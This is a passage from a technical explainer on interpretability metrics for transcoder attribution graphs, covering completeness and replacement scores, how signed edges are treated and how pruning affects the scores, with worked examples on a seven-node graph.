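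The effect of deleting errors therefore has to be tested by experiment. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a test by Marks and colleagues, whose graphs have error nodes for the residual stream as well as for attention and MLP outputs. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted their model, while removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage. A likely reason is that the residual stream carries everything earlier layers have written, so an error there can include information from all of them, whereas an MLP error contains only the part of one layer's output that the features miss. The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* have only MLP errors, so the milder result is more relevant to them, although it comes from a different kind of graph.

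## What does the completeness score measure, and why is it higher than the replacement score?

The replacement score depends on whole paths, so a few large errors close to the output can greatly reduce it. The completeness score, C, is computed from single nodes. For each feature and output token, we take the share of its inputs that comes from tokens and features rather than errors. C is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

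The formula for influence gives output tokens zero, so their weight is their probability instead, as it is in the pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues give for pruning edges. If $v_n$ is the weight of node $n$ and $e_n$ is the share of its inputs that comes from error nodes, then

$$C = \frac{\sum_n v_n\,(1 - e_n)}{\sum_n v_n}.$$

On the seven-node graph, three nodes have inputs:

| Node | Weight | Share not from errors | Product |
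|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| F2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| F1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Total | 2.1 | | 1.625 |

C is 1.625 / 2.1 = 0.774, while the replacement score of the same graph is only 0.525.

Leaving the output token T out of the average would change C to 0.825 / 1.1 = 0.75. "Share" refers to the edges' weights, not their number. Birardi and Paulo define completeness as a weighted "fraction of incoming edges", which a reader could take as a count. In the small graph, a count would give 0.625, because five of the eight edges start at a token or a feature.

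### Partial credit

The chains from the previous section show how completeness gives partial credit. If every node in a chain gets 0.2 of its inputs from errors, R falls as the chain gets longer, but C stays at 0.8 because it averages over the nodes, and each node scores 0.8.

A more extreme case is a seven-step chain with no errors, except that one feature gets all of its input from an error node. R is 0 whichever feature this is, but C depends on the feature's position. If the feature feeds the output directly, only it and the output have any weight. The output is fully explained and the feature is not explained at all, so C is 0.5. If the feature is next to the token, seven nodes have equal weight and six of them are fully explained, so C is 6/7, or about 0.86.

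In both cases, C ignores everything behind the break. Those features have no path to the output, so their weight is zero.

### A formula that links the two scores

Given the graph's mean path length L, we can calculate C from R or R from C. The relation follows from the random walk, where the weight $v_n$ is the probability that a walk passes through node $n$, including the output token where it starts.

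1. A walk that is at node $n$ steps to an error with probability $e_n$. The sum of $v_n e_n$ over all nodes is therefore the probability that a walk ends at an error, which is $1 - R$. (On the small graph, this is 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.475.)
2. A walk takes exactly one step from each node it visits that has inputs. The sum of $v_n$ over these nodes is therefore the average number of steps in a walk, which is L. (On the small graph, this is 1 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.1.)
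3. By definition, $1 - C$ is the first sum divided by the second.

This gives

$$C = 1 - \frac{1 - R}{L}.$$

For the small graph, the formula gives 1 − 0.475 / 2.1 = 0.774, as before. If the output probabilities add up to less than 1, both sums shrink by the same factor, so the formula still holds.

$1 - R$ is the probability that a path traced back to the prompt hits an error, and $1 - C$ is the number of errors hit per step. The first is like a car's chance of breaking down on a journey, and the second is like its number of breakdowns per mile.

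The derivation requires the inputs of every feature and output token to sum to 1. This fails if the graph includes features whose inputs nobody has traced, because some walks then stop at a node that is neither a token nor an error. In the earlier example where the inputs of F1 are unknown, half of all walks end at F1, 0.15 at E and 0.35 at errors. R is then 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3 and C is 1 − 0.35 / 1.6 = 0.78, but the formula gives a C of 0.56. If we count F1 as an error, R is 0.15 and C is 0.47, which matches the formula.

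### Longer graphs get a higher completeness score

Every walk takes at least one step, so L is at least 1 and C is never lower than R. They are equal only if there are no errors at all or if every path has a single step. For a given R, C rises with the length of the paths:

| Mean path length | C when R = 0.4 | C when R = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
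| 5 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

A graph can gain completeness this way without explaining anything more. Suppose we insert a feature between F2 and T in the small graph that only copies F2. T now gets its 0.6 from the copy, and the copy gets all of its input from F2. The same walks end at the same places, so R is still 0.525. 60% of them now take one more step, so L goes up from 2.1 to 2.7 and C from 0.774 to 0.824. The new node is fully explained and has a lot of influence, so it raises the average.

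Chains of features that repeat each other are common in PLT graphs, so a PLT graph will usually have a lower R than a CLT graph with the same C.

### Two graphs of one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for two graphs of the same prompt, one built with a CLT and the other with PLTs. Both sets of transcoders have 10 million features and come from the 18-layer model. The last two columns follow from the formula.

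| Graph | C | R | Errors per step (1 − C) | Implied L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 1.95 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 2.9 |

The two graphs have similar completeness scores, but the CLT graph traces 61% of the influence back to the prompt and the PLT graph only 37%. At each step, the PLTs miss only slightly more than the CLT. The PLT graph needs about one more step on average, and each step adds another chance of error.

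If the PLT graph kept its error rate of 0.22 per step but had the CLT graph's path length of 1.95, its R would be 1 − 0.22 × 1.95 = 0.57. This would shrink the gap in R between the two graphs from 0.24 to 0.04, so we estimate that most of the gap comes from the PLT graph's longer paths.

The published scores are rounded to two decimal places, so the implied L is between 1.88 and 2.03 for the CLT graph and between 2.78 and 2.95 for the PLT graph. These ranges don't overlap, so rounding can't explain the difference. Ameisen and colleagues link to pruned graphs beside these scores. If the scores are for the pruned graphs, with removed nodes counted as errors, the formula still applies, but L is the path length after pruning.

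### Measured path lengths

Ameisen and colleagues use average path length to measure how hard a graph is to read. Their values for the capital-city analogy, 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs, aren't quite the L in the formula, because they only cover paths that start at tokens. L also covers paths that start at errors, which tend to be shorter, since an error can feed straight into the output while most tokens act through features. In the small graph, paths from E have an average length of (0.3 × 2 + 0.225 × 3) / 0.525 = 2.43, paths from error nodes average 1.74, and all paths together average 2.1.

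So for any one graph we should expect L to be somewhat below the length that Ameisen and colleagues measure. The implied values are lower than the measured ones, at 1.95 versus 2.3 for the CLT and 2.9 versus 3.7 for the PLTs, but they come from a different prompt, so this is only a loose check. The ratio of PLTs to CLT is similar on both prompts, about 1.5 for the implied values and 1.6 for the measured ones.

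### Why CLTs have shorter paths

The main reason for the difference is amplification, as in the chain of seven Copenhagen features. Models seem to have a good reason to amplify, since anything an early layer writes to the residual stream gets fainter in later layers unless they write it again. Each layer normalizes the stream before reading it, dividing by a number that grows with the stream. Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner found that the stream grows exponentially in size from layer to layer in several families of language models, including GPT-2, and Ameisen and colleagues saw the same growth in their 18-layer model.

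PLTs need a separate feature for each layer that writes "Copenhagen" again, whereas one CLT feature can write it at all of those layers. The edge from that CLT feature to a later feature adds up what the CLT feature writes at every layer in between.

The CLT may still fail to reconstruct part of each MLP's output along the way, and those errors feed into later features. But a walk back from a later feature encounters them in only one step, rather than at every link in a chain.

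The shortcut can give a CLT graph a different causal structure from the model it is meant to explain. In the same Copenhagen example, the PLT graph has Copenhagen features that activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph contains none of this. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it. Someone relying on the CLT graph would not expect that suppressing "Denmark" halfway through the model could weaken "Copenhagen" in later layers.

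Neither score would reveal a shortcut that the original model doesn't take. Both are computed from the edges of the local replacement model, and such a shortcut raises R because it removes steps at which the trace could fail. Detecting it takes experiments on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed a feature in both the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects on later layers. CLTs and PLTs were about equally good at predicting the direction of the change. PLTs had a smaller error one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest PLTs the errors built up slightly faster over the next several layers. On these tests, CLTs are not clearly less faithful than PLTs. However, the results are averages over many perturbations, so they don't show whether the original model takes any particular shortcut.

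### Counting nodes that have no inputs

Including tokens and error nodes in the average can change the completeness score without changing the replacement score. The simplest way to compute the share of a node's inputs that doesn't come from errors is to add up the error columns in its row of the normalized matrix and subtract the sum from 1. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so their rows contain only zeros and the subtraction gives 1. A program that averages over all nodes therefore counts every token and error node as fully explained.

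The weights of these extra nodes add up to 1, because every walk ends at exactly one of them. The formula becomes

$$C = 1 - \frac{1 - R}{L + 1},$$

and the small graph scores 1 − 0.475 / 3.1 = 0.847 instead of 0.774.

The extra nodes raise C most for bad graphs. In the earlier example of transcoders whose features never activate, R and C (as defined above) are both 0.1. With the extra nodes, C is 1 − 0.9 / 2 = 0.55. Since L is at least 1, C calculated this way is always at least (1 + R) / 2, so it is at least 0.5 even for a graph that explains nothing.

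We can use this bound to check published numbers. The CLT graph above has an R of 0.61, so its C would be at least 0.805 if the extra nodes were included, but the reported value is 0.80. Rounding could barely explain the difference, and only if nearly every path in the graph had a single step, which is implausible. Ameisen and colleagues therefore almost certainly left these nodes out.

Scores from other software, including the circuit-tracer library, need the same check. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a library for training CLTs, uses circuit-tracer to compute its graphs. It reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores imply a mean path length of about 4 if the average leaves out tokens and errors, and about 3 if it includes them. Both lengths are plausible, and the scores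 are so heavily rounded that they fit any length from 2.7 to 5.6 even under the first definition. We therefore can't tell from them which average circuit-tracer uses. Running its scoring code on a graph as small as the one here would tell us, because the two definitions give 0.774 and 0.847.

(The formula applies to one graph at a time. When a paper reports scores averaged over many prompts, dividing the average of $1 - R$ by the average of $1 - C$ still gives a mean path length, but one in which graphs with more errors per step count for more.)

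### Other meanings of "completeness"

"Completeness" has a different meaning in circuit discovery, where researchers look for a small set of a model's components, called a circuit, that performs a particular task. Wang and colleagues, who studied how a model works out which of two names should end a sentence, called a circuit complete if it contains all the nodes the model uses for the task. They test this by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two still perform about equally well. Niels and Iván, two researchers in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, give the example of a component that normally does the job and keeps a backup component switched off. A circuit that includes only the first component performs as well as the full model. If we remove that component from both, the circuit fails but the full model uses the backup,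 so the circuit is incomplete. Niels and Iván also criticise the test, partly because it only involves removing components and so doesn't show whether adding one would improve the circuit.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reverses the test by removing the whole circuit from the model and measuring how much performance drops. If a backup remains outside the circuit, the drop will be small.

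An attribution graph could have a completeness score of 1 and still leave out backup mechanisms that were inactive on the prompt, because the graph includes only features that were active.

In input attribution, each part of an input gets a number for its contribution to the output, and completeness means that these numbers add up to the model's response. *Soft Local Completeness* (Haddad, Barkan et al., 2025) argues that completeness alone doesn't make an explanation faithful. Attribution graphs automatically have a version of this property, because the error nodes supply whatever is missing from a feature's input. This holds even when errors supply 90% of every node's input and the completeness score is 0.1.

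## What happens to the scores when edges have opposite signs?

An edge in an attribution graph can lower its target as well as raise it. In the seven-node graph, F1 lowers T through its direct edge and raises T through F2, while the errors X1 and X2 only lower other nodes. Both scores need non-negative weights, because they treat a node's inputs as shares of a whole. Anyone computing them must first decide how to handle the negative weights, and depending on that choice, this graph's replacement score is 0.525, 0.75 or 1.5.

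### Three ways to handle a minus sign

So far we have used the absolute values of edge weights, following the pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues. This assumes that inhibition needs explaining as much as excitation does, so an error that suppresses a feature leaves as much unexplained as an error of the same size that excites it.

They also mention a simpler option, clamping negative weights to zero, as Walker and Ewetz do. Clamping assumes that we can explain an active node by what pushed it up and ignore what held it back. A node that only inhibits others therefore gets no influence.

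Clamping also removes some positive indirect effects. If a token lowers a feature G, and G lowers the output, the token raises the output through G. Clamping deletes both edges, so the token gets no credit for this effect, whereas taking absolute values keeps the path.

The remaining option is to keep the signs and divide each edge weight by the node's net input instead of the sum of the absolute weights. F2 receives +4 from F1, +2 from E and −2 from X2, for a net input of 4, so the signed shares are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, which still sum to 1. This assumes that an input matters in proportion to its share of the node's final value, with inhibitors counted as negative.

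The rest of the calculation is the same in all three cases. For the seven-node graph it gives:

| | Absolute values | Clamping | Signed shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of F2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Influence of F1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Influence of E | 0.525 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Influence of X1 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Influence of X2 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Influence of X3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Replacement score | 0.525 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
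| Completeness score | 0.774 | 0.889 | 1.19 |

Clamping negative edges to zero raises the replacement score R here because the error nodes X1 and X2 have only negative edges and drop out. The remaining error node, X3, supplies 2 of the 8 units of positive input to T. Clamping doesn't always raise the score. If X1 and X2 had positive edges and some features had negative ones, clamping would remove those features and keep the errors.

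### Why a signed share is not a fraction

With signed shares, the token supplies 150% of T's input and the errors supply −50%. These numbers are correct in one sense, since deleting the error nodes raises T's input to 150% of its original value, as we saw earlier. In general, a source's signed influence is the fraction of the output's input that we would lose by deleting that source, as long as no feature crosses its threshold and bias terms add nothing. For example, deleting X3 takes T from 6 to 4, a loss of a third.

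But a graph can't explain 150% of the output, and the signed completeness score of 1.19 has the same problem. Even a signed replacement score of exactly 1 would be ambiguous. It could mean that the graph has no errors, or that it has large errors whose effects on the output add up to zero.

Signed shares can also grow without limit. Suppose every node in a four-step chain receives +10 from the node before it and −9 from an error. Each node's net input is 1, so the chain's signed share is 10 at every step. The token then has a signed influence of 10,000, and the errors have −9,999. With absolute values, the chain's share is 10/19 at each step and R is 0.08, a reasonable score for a chain in which errors supply almost half of every node's input.

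A small change in one edge can also cause a large change in a signed share. If a node receives +10 and −9.9, its net input is 0.1 and the positive edge's signed share is 100. If the negative edge weakens to −9.8, that share falls to 50, while the positive edge's absolute share only rises from 0.503 to 0.505.

Signed shares also need a meaningful zero, which logits don't have, because adding the same number to every logit in the vocabulary leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Hanna and Ameisen therefore subtract the average of all the vectors that turn the final residual stream into logits. An edge into an output token then measures how much a source raises that token's logit relative to the average logit.

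The choice of reference point also matters when we use absolute values. Take the token U from earlier, which receives +3 from F1 and +1 from X3, and suppose we want to know why the model preferred T to U. The inputs to the difference between the two logits are +6 from F2, −5 from F1 and +1 from X3. The shares are now 6/12 for F2, 5/12 for F1 and 1/12 for X3, so R rises from 0.525 to 0.625, even though the transcoders and their errors haven't changed. This choice comes up in practice because the circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues lets users trace back from a direction they choose instead of a single logit.

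### Which treatment current tools use

Absolute values seem to be the usual choice, although the evidence is indirect. The published pseudocode uses them, and they fit the way Ameisen and colleagues tested influence between features. They compared influence with the size of the change that followed when they switched a feature off, ignoring the direction of the change because influence is unsigned. If negative edges were clamped to zero instead, a feature that only inhibits others would have no influence in that test but could cause a large change.

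Hanna and Ameisen, who used circuit-tracer for their graphs, write that they compute influence by the same procedure, which is consistent with both options. The library's package page lists the file that contains the influence calculation but doesn't mention signs.

Running a tool on the seven-node graph would also show how it handles negative edges. A replacement score of 0.525 means it uses absolute values, and 0.75 means it uses clamping. The completeness score would still show whether the average includes tokens and errors, because all four possible values differ (0.774 or 0.847 with absolute values, 0.889 or 0.923 with clamping).

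### Cancellation within one node

Suppose a node receives +10 and −9 from two features and +1 from an error, for a net input of 2. The error's share is 1/20 (5%) if we use absolute values, 1/11 (9%) if we clamp negative edges to zero, and 1/2 (50%) if we divide by the net input.

Deleting the error would halve the node's input, so 5% looks far too low. If the node's threshold were 1.5, the node would be active only because of the error. But to explain why the node has the value 2, we mostly need to know about the two large inputs that nearly cancel, and the graph has a feature for each. The absolute share measures how much of the activity going into the node we can identify, while the signed share measures how much of what remains after cancellation depends on the error. The two measures are close when inputs mostly agree in sign, and the gap between them grows as more of the input cancels.

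The opposite case is a node that receives +1 from a feature, +10 from the error node of one layer and −10 from the error node of another. This could happen if one MLP writes something to the residual stream, a later MLP removes it, and the transcoders have no feature for either step. The errors' share is 20/21, or 95%, with absolute values and 91% with clamping. Their signed share is 0%, since deleting both errors would leave the node's value unchanged.

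Calling this node fully explained would still be rash. If the model did the same thing on a slightly different prompt but the two errors no longer cancelled exactly, they could easily outweigh the feature. A high error share is a fair warning here, even though the errors have no net effect on this prompt.

### The score depends on how finely we split the sources

Cancellation causes another problem because the number of nodes that represent the same input depends partly on the transcoder. If a node receives +1 from a feature and +1 from an error, the error's share is 50% under every treatment. If two features that contribute +5 and −4 replace the single feature, the node's total input is still 2, but the absolute error share falls to 10%. The table collects the examples so far.

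| Inputs to the node | Error share, absolute | Error share, clamped | Error share, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features +10 and −9, error +1 | 5% | 9% | 50% |
| Feature +1, errors +10 and −10 | 95% | 91% | 0% |
| Feature +1, error +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Features +5 and −4, error +1 | 10% | 17% | 50% |

Splitting a source into parts of opposite sign increases the total of the absolute weights, since $|a + b| \le |a| + |b|$, while splitting it into parts of the same sign leaves the total unchanged. Splitting features more finely can therefore only lower a node's error share, and splitting error nodes more finely can only raise it. The same is true if we clamp the weights instead of taking absolute values. Only the signed share stays the same however we divide the sources, because it depends only on their sums.

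Attribution graphs split features more finely than errors. An error node covers a whole layer at one position, so its edge is already a net sum. If the transcoders missed two contributions of +5 and −4, the error edge is +1. But each feature has its own edge, and the largest CLT for the 18-layer model has about five active features for every error node (88 features and 17 error nodes per token, since the model's first layer has no MLP).

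We can estimate how much this matters in a simple case. Suppose a node receives five inputs of size 1 from features, and the transcoders have missed five more inputs of size 1, all at the same layer and position. Each of the ten is equally likely to be positive or negative. The five features always count as 5, but the missed inputs are combined into one edge, whose size is 5, 3 or 1 depending on how they cancel. Averaged over all combinations of signs, the error share is about 25%, even though the transcoders missed half of the inputs.

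Real contributions don't have random signs, and the ones a transcoder misses might mostly have the same sign. But the example shows that if the missed contributions cancel about as often as the captured ones do, the scores will make a graph look more complete than it is.

A better transcoder can also get a worse score because contributions of opposite sign cancel inside error nodes. Suppose a node receives +3 from a feature and +1 from an error, and the error is the sum of two missed contributions of +5 and −4. The error's share is 1/4, or 25%. If a larger transcoder learns a feature for the +5, the error becomes −4 and its share rises to 4/12, or 33%. The share falls to zero only when the transcoder also learns the −4. With clamping, it would fall to zero as soon as the transcoder learned the +5, although the large inhibitory input would still be unexplained.

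The same issue complicates comparisons between transcoder designs. A CLT feature's positive contribution at one layer can cancel its negative contribution at another within a single edge, before the absolute value is taken. Two PLT features making the same contributions would have separate edges, and both would count in full. Two designs can therefore have equally large errors at a node and still get different completeness scores.

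### Cancellation between paths

A source can also affect the output through two paths that partly cancel each other. In the seven-node graph, F1 supplies all 4 units of F2's input, and F2 adds 6 to T's input, but F1's direct edge to T is −2. Switching F1 off reduces F2's input to 0, which removes both the 6 from F2 and the −2 from F1. T's input falls from 6 to 2, a change of two thirds, which is F1's signed influence.

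If the direct edge were −6 instead of −2, T's input would be 6 − 6 + 2 = 2. Switching F1 off would remove the 6 that reaches T through F2 and also the −6 from the direct edge, so T's input would stay at 2 and F1 would have no net effect. But F1's influence computed with absolute values would rise from 0.5 to 0.64, because the stronger direct edge adds to the path through F2 instead of cancelling it.

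This affects the replacement score through F1's error, X1, which acts on T only through F1. Deleting X1 would change F1 from 2 to 3, but F1's positive and negative effects on T would grow by the same amount, so T's input would still be 2. Yet X1 has an influence of 0.16 with absolute values, all of which lowers R even though the error doesn't affect the output.

Taking absolute values only after multiplying and adding the signed shares would fix this case, but it would bring back the exploding shares. Clamping doesn't help, because it drops the direct edge and leaves F1 with an influence of 0.5 through F2, whether the direct edge is −2 or −6.

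The problem affects only paths that pass through different features. Routes between the same two nodes that run only through attention heads and the residual stream are summed into a single edge, so any opposite-signed contributions cancel before scoring.

An experiment by Ameisen and colleagues gives some evidence of how common such cancellation is. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured the relative change in each downstream feature. The rank correlation between influence and the size of the change was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both rank the pairs of features in the same order. A pair of features connected by strong paths that cancel would have a large influence and no measured effect. The scatter plots for three example prompts show relatively few such pairs.

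That is reassuring, with two reservations. Each test held the MLP outputs fixed from the layer of the switched-off feature to two layers later, which blocked some of the indirect paths that might have cancelled. The experiment also covered only features, so it did not test whether the influence of error nodes predicts their effects, which matters because the replacement score depends on the influence of errors and tokens.

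### Why absolute values are still the usual choice

Despite these problems, absolute values have advantages over the alternatives. They keep both scores between 0 and 1 and make the random walk possible. They also work when large inputs nearly cancel, because the sum of the absolute weights is still large.

They also keep inhibitory nodes in view. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "can't answer" that other features suppress when the model recognises a name or knows the answer to a question. If such a feature were still weakly active on some prompt, the features holding it down would be an important part of the story. Absolute values give them influence and clamping gives them none. (No treatment of signs helps with a feature that inhibition has switched off completely, because it isn't in the graph.)

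Influence is unsigned, so it doesn't show whether a feature pushes the model towards an output or away from it. Hanna and Ameisen studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the word "accountant". They found features that represent the planned word, and measured what share of the influence on the output passes through them. To find out whether these features pushed the models towards the right article or away from it, they set the features to zero. This made the models worse at "an" and had little effect on "a", even though the two kinds of prompt had roughly equal numbers of planning features.

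An error can therefore be decisive even when the error share computed with absolute values is low. A simple additional check is to add up the signed error edges into the output and into each of the most influential features, then divide each sum by the node's net input. If this signed share is much larger than the absolute one, as in the example with +10, −9 and +1, features are cancelling each other and the score makes the node look better explained than it is. If it is much smaller, the errors are cancelling each other.

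### Comparisons on real graphs

A limited search found no study that computes the two scores with and without edge signs on transcoder graphs. The closest is an experiment by Walker and Ewetz, whose graphs connect sentences in a prompt to sentences in the model's response and have no features or error nodes.

They argue that as negative values spread through a graph, the calculation becomes unstable, with magnitudes becoming erratic, signs flipping repeatedly, and information canceling out. They point out that earlier methods for explaining neural networks, such as layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, also suppress negative signals. In one of their examples, the signed, unnormalized version gave negative totals to important prompt sentences and made only an irrelevant sentence look influential.

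To test this, they compared three versions of their method on 100 questions that need several steps of reasoning. One clamps negative values and normalizes each row, one only clamps, and one uses the raw signed values. They removed prompt sentences in order of their calculated importance and tracked how fast the probability of the model's original answer fell. If the order is good, the probability falls quickly, so lower numbers are better. RISE and MAS are two ways to score the fall. These are the results for two Qwen-3 models when the edge weights came from removing sentences one at a time:

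| Model and measure | Clamped and normalized | Clamped only | Raw signed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, RISE | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| 8B, MAS | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| 14B, RISE | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |
| 14B, MAS | 0.179 | 0.205 | 0.254 |

Walker and Ewetz conclude that both clamping and normalization are necessary, but their results support normalization more clearly than clamping. The difference between the last two columns shows the effect of signs alone. It is at most 0.007 in three of the four rows, and in one of those three it favors the version without clamping. Only the last row shows a sizeable benefit from clamping. With edge weights based on attention and gradients, the three versions scored almost the same, and on the 8B model the clamped version without normalization scored slightly better than the full method.

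The experiment also leaves out the comparisons that matter most for attribution graphs. It has no version with absolute values, so it can't show whether they are better or worse than clamping. The signed version isn't divided by the net input or otherwise normalized, which is partly why its values explode.

Researchers could recompute both scores under each treatment for transcoder graphs they already have, without running the model again. The circuit-tracer library can save a raw graph to a file, and the edge weights keep their signs until the scoring step removes them. Finding out which treatment best predicts the effect of an error would take more work, because researchers would have to delete error nodes and measure how the output changes.

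## How do pruning and hand-picked subgraphs change the scores?

Researchers prune an attribution graph before reading it, so the full graph's scores don't describe the version they read. Scores for the pruned graph have to account for what pruning removed.

### Pruning in two steps

The algorithm that Ameisen and colleagues use removes nodes first and then edges. It ranks all the nodes, including the error nodes, by their influence on the output. Then it adds up the influences from the top of the list and keeps nodes until the running total reaches 80% of the sum for the whole graph. On the seven-node graph, the influences add up to 2.1:

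| Node | Influence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.6 | 29% |
| E | 0.525 | 54% |
| F1 | 0.5 | 77% |
| X3 | 0.2 | 87% |
| X2 | 0.15 | 94% |
| X1 | 0.125 | 100% |

The published pseudocode keeps the nodes whose running total is at most 80%, which are F2, E and F1. A version that also keeps the node that takes the total past 80% would keep X3 as well. The output token T has no influence, so a working program has to exempt output tokens, or this rule would remove them.

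The second step recomputes the shares and influences for the nodes that remain. It scores each edge by multiplying the edge's share by its target's weight in the completeness score. This score is the probability that a random walk takes that edge. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score.

Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read, and they call them arbitrary. With these settings, a graph typically keeps about a tenth of its nodes and one in 500 of its edges, although the numbers depend on the length of the prompt.

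Other researchers use other settings. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) pruned at 80% for nodes and 95% for edges with the circuit-tracer library. They used 50% for one figure comparing graphs of the same sentence in French, English and German. Birardi and Paulo used 80% and 85%.

### What happens to the removed nodes

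A removed feature still did something in the model, and the scores depend on how the calculation treats it. There are at least three options, and the small graph gives a different result for each when we remove F1:

| Treatment of F1 | R | C |
|---|---|---|
| Kept (full graph) | 0.525 | 0.774 |
| Counted as an error | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Merged into an existing error node | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Deleted, with the other shares renormalized | 0.375 | 0.64 |

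Ameisen and colleagues count removed nodes as errors, just like nodes whose inputs nobody has traced.

With this rule, removing a feature can never raise either score. Each walk that reaches the removed feature stops there and counts as one error. If the feature had stayed, the walk would have taken at least one more step and ended in at most one error. Removal therefore can't reduce the number of errors or increase the number of steps, and C is 1 minus the ratio of errors to steps. Any loss in R or C is the tradeoff for a simpler graph.

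Deleting F1 instead leaves F2 with inputs of +2 from E and −2 from X2, so each gets a share of 0.5. T gets 0.75 of its input from F2 and 0.25 from X3. R is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, as though the model had never had F1. Deleting error nodes distorts the scores more. The 80% rule in the pseudocode drops all three error nodes of the small graph. If they were deleted, R and C would both be 1, as though the graph explained everything, even though it traces about half of the influence.

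This mistake is easy to make because the edge-pruning step works on the same kind of renormalized graph. Renormalizing is reasonable for choosing which edges to display, but a score computed from the renormalized matrix would be too high.

Lindsey and colleagues instead merge each removed feature into the error node at the same layer and position, adding the two outputs before taking absolute values. Suppose X2 is the error node that shares F1's layer and position. F1 gives +4 to F2 and X2 gives −2, so the merged error gives +2. The merged error also takes over F1's edge of −2 to T. E now supplies half of F2's input, and R is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

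A good argument for merging is that it gives the same graph as a transcoder that had never learned F1. That transcoder's reconstruction would have lacked F1's contribution, so its error would have been larger by exactly that vector. But contributions of opposite sign cancel inside the merged node, so merging can only raise R or leave it unchanged, compared with counting each removed feature as a separate error. Here it doubles R for the same set of visible nodes.

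### The price of a smaller graph

Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off on one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Node threshold | C | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

The first cuts lower completeness only slightly. Going from 236 nodes to 137 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04, whereas going from 55 to 27 removes 28 nodes and lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node.

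The table gives no replacement scores, but the earlier formula, $1 - R = L(1 - C)$, suggests that R falls faster than C. If the mean path length were 2 throughout, the drop in C from 0.87 to 0.70 would take R from 0.74 to 0.40. The real drop in R would be somewhat smaller, because walks that stop at removed nodes shorten the average path.

More generally, Ameisen and colleagues find that they can reduce the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing completeness by only 20%. A loss of very roughly 20% is built into the pruning threshold. C is the proportion of steps in the random walk that don't land on an error node, so it is the share of total influence held by tokens and features (1.625 out of 2.1 on the small graph). Pruning ranks nodes by this same influence and keeps 80% of the total. The loss can be smaller than 20% because some of the removed influence belonged to error nodes,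 or larger because a walk that stops at a removed feature never reaches the nodes behind it.

The number of nodes needed to meet the 80% threshold depends on how evenly influence is spread. If every node had equal influence, it would take 80% of the nodes to hold 80% of the influence. Real graphs need about a tenth of their nodes, so their influence is concentrated in a small part of the graph.

### Sparse training or hard pruning

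A graph can be small because the transcoder had few active features or because someone pruned it. To test which is better, Lindsey and colleagues took CLTs with the same architecture, trained on GPT-2 to have different numbers of active features per token, and pruned the resulting graphs at different thresholds. They then compared the replacement scores of graphs that ended up about equally sparse.

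For a given final size, a moderately pruned graph from a fairly dense transcoder scored better than either an unpruned graph from a very sparse transcoder or a very heavily pruned graph from a very dense one. The transcoder should have an estimated 5–10 times as many active features per token as the final graph, so a final graph with about 10 per token would need a transcoder trained to have 50 to 100.

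A likely reason is that training and pruning use different information to choose features. The sparsity penalty in training has to work for all kinds of text, so it favours features that help reconstruct the MLP's output in general. Pruning happens after the prompt and output are known, so it can drop a strongly active feature that is irrelevant to that output and keep a weak one that matters. Pruning presumably stops helping when the influence is spread over so many features that any small selection misses most of it.

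The estimate depends on the scoring rule. Lindsey and colleagues merge removed features into the error nodes, where their contributions can partly cancel. This favours heavy pruning because more features end up in the same error node. The best ratio might be lower if each removed feature counted as a separate error. The comparison also covers only the replacement score and the number of features, not whether the denser transcoder's features are as easy to interpret.

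### Subgraphs pinned by a person or a program

On Neuronpedia, users can pin the nodes they consider important and combine them into named groups called supernodes. The site then calculates both scores for the pinned subgraph, treating every feature outside it as an error. This is in effect pruning, except that the user chooses which nodes to keep.

Birardi and Paulo automated the choice. For each graph, a language model writes four or five short "probe prompts" about the concepts involved, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". A program records which tokens activate each feature most strongly across these prompts, and fixed rules turn the pattern into a role and a name. For instance, a feature that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" becomes "Say (Austin)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode, and the program leaves out features that behave inconsistently or don't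 fit the rules.

Their main example is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", run on Gemma-2-2B with a public CLT. The same prompt has a subgraph that a person annotated by hand, so the two can be compared:

| Subgraph | Features | Supernodes | C | R | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
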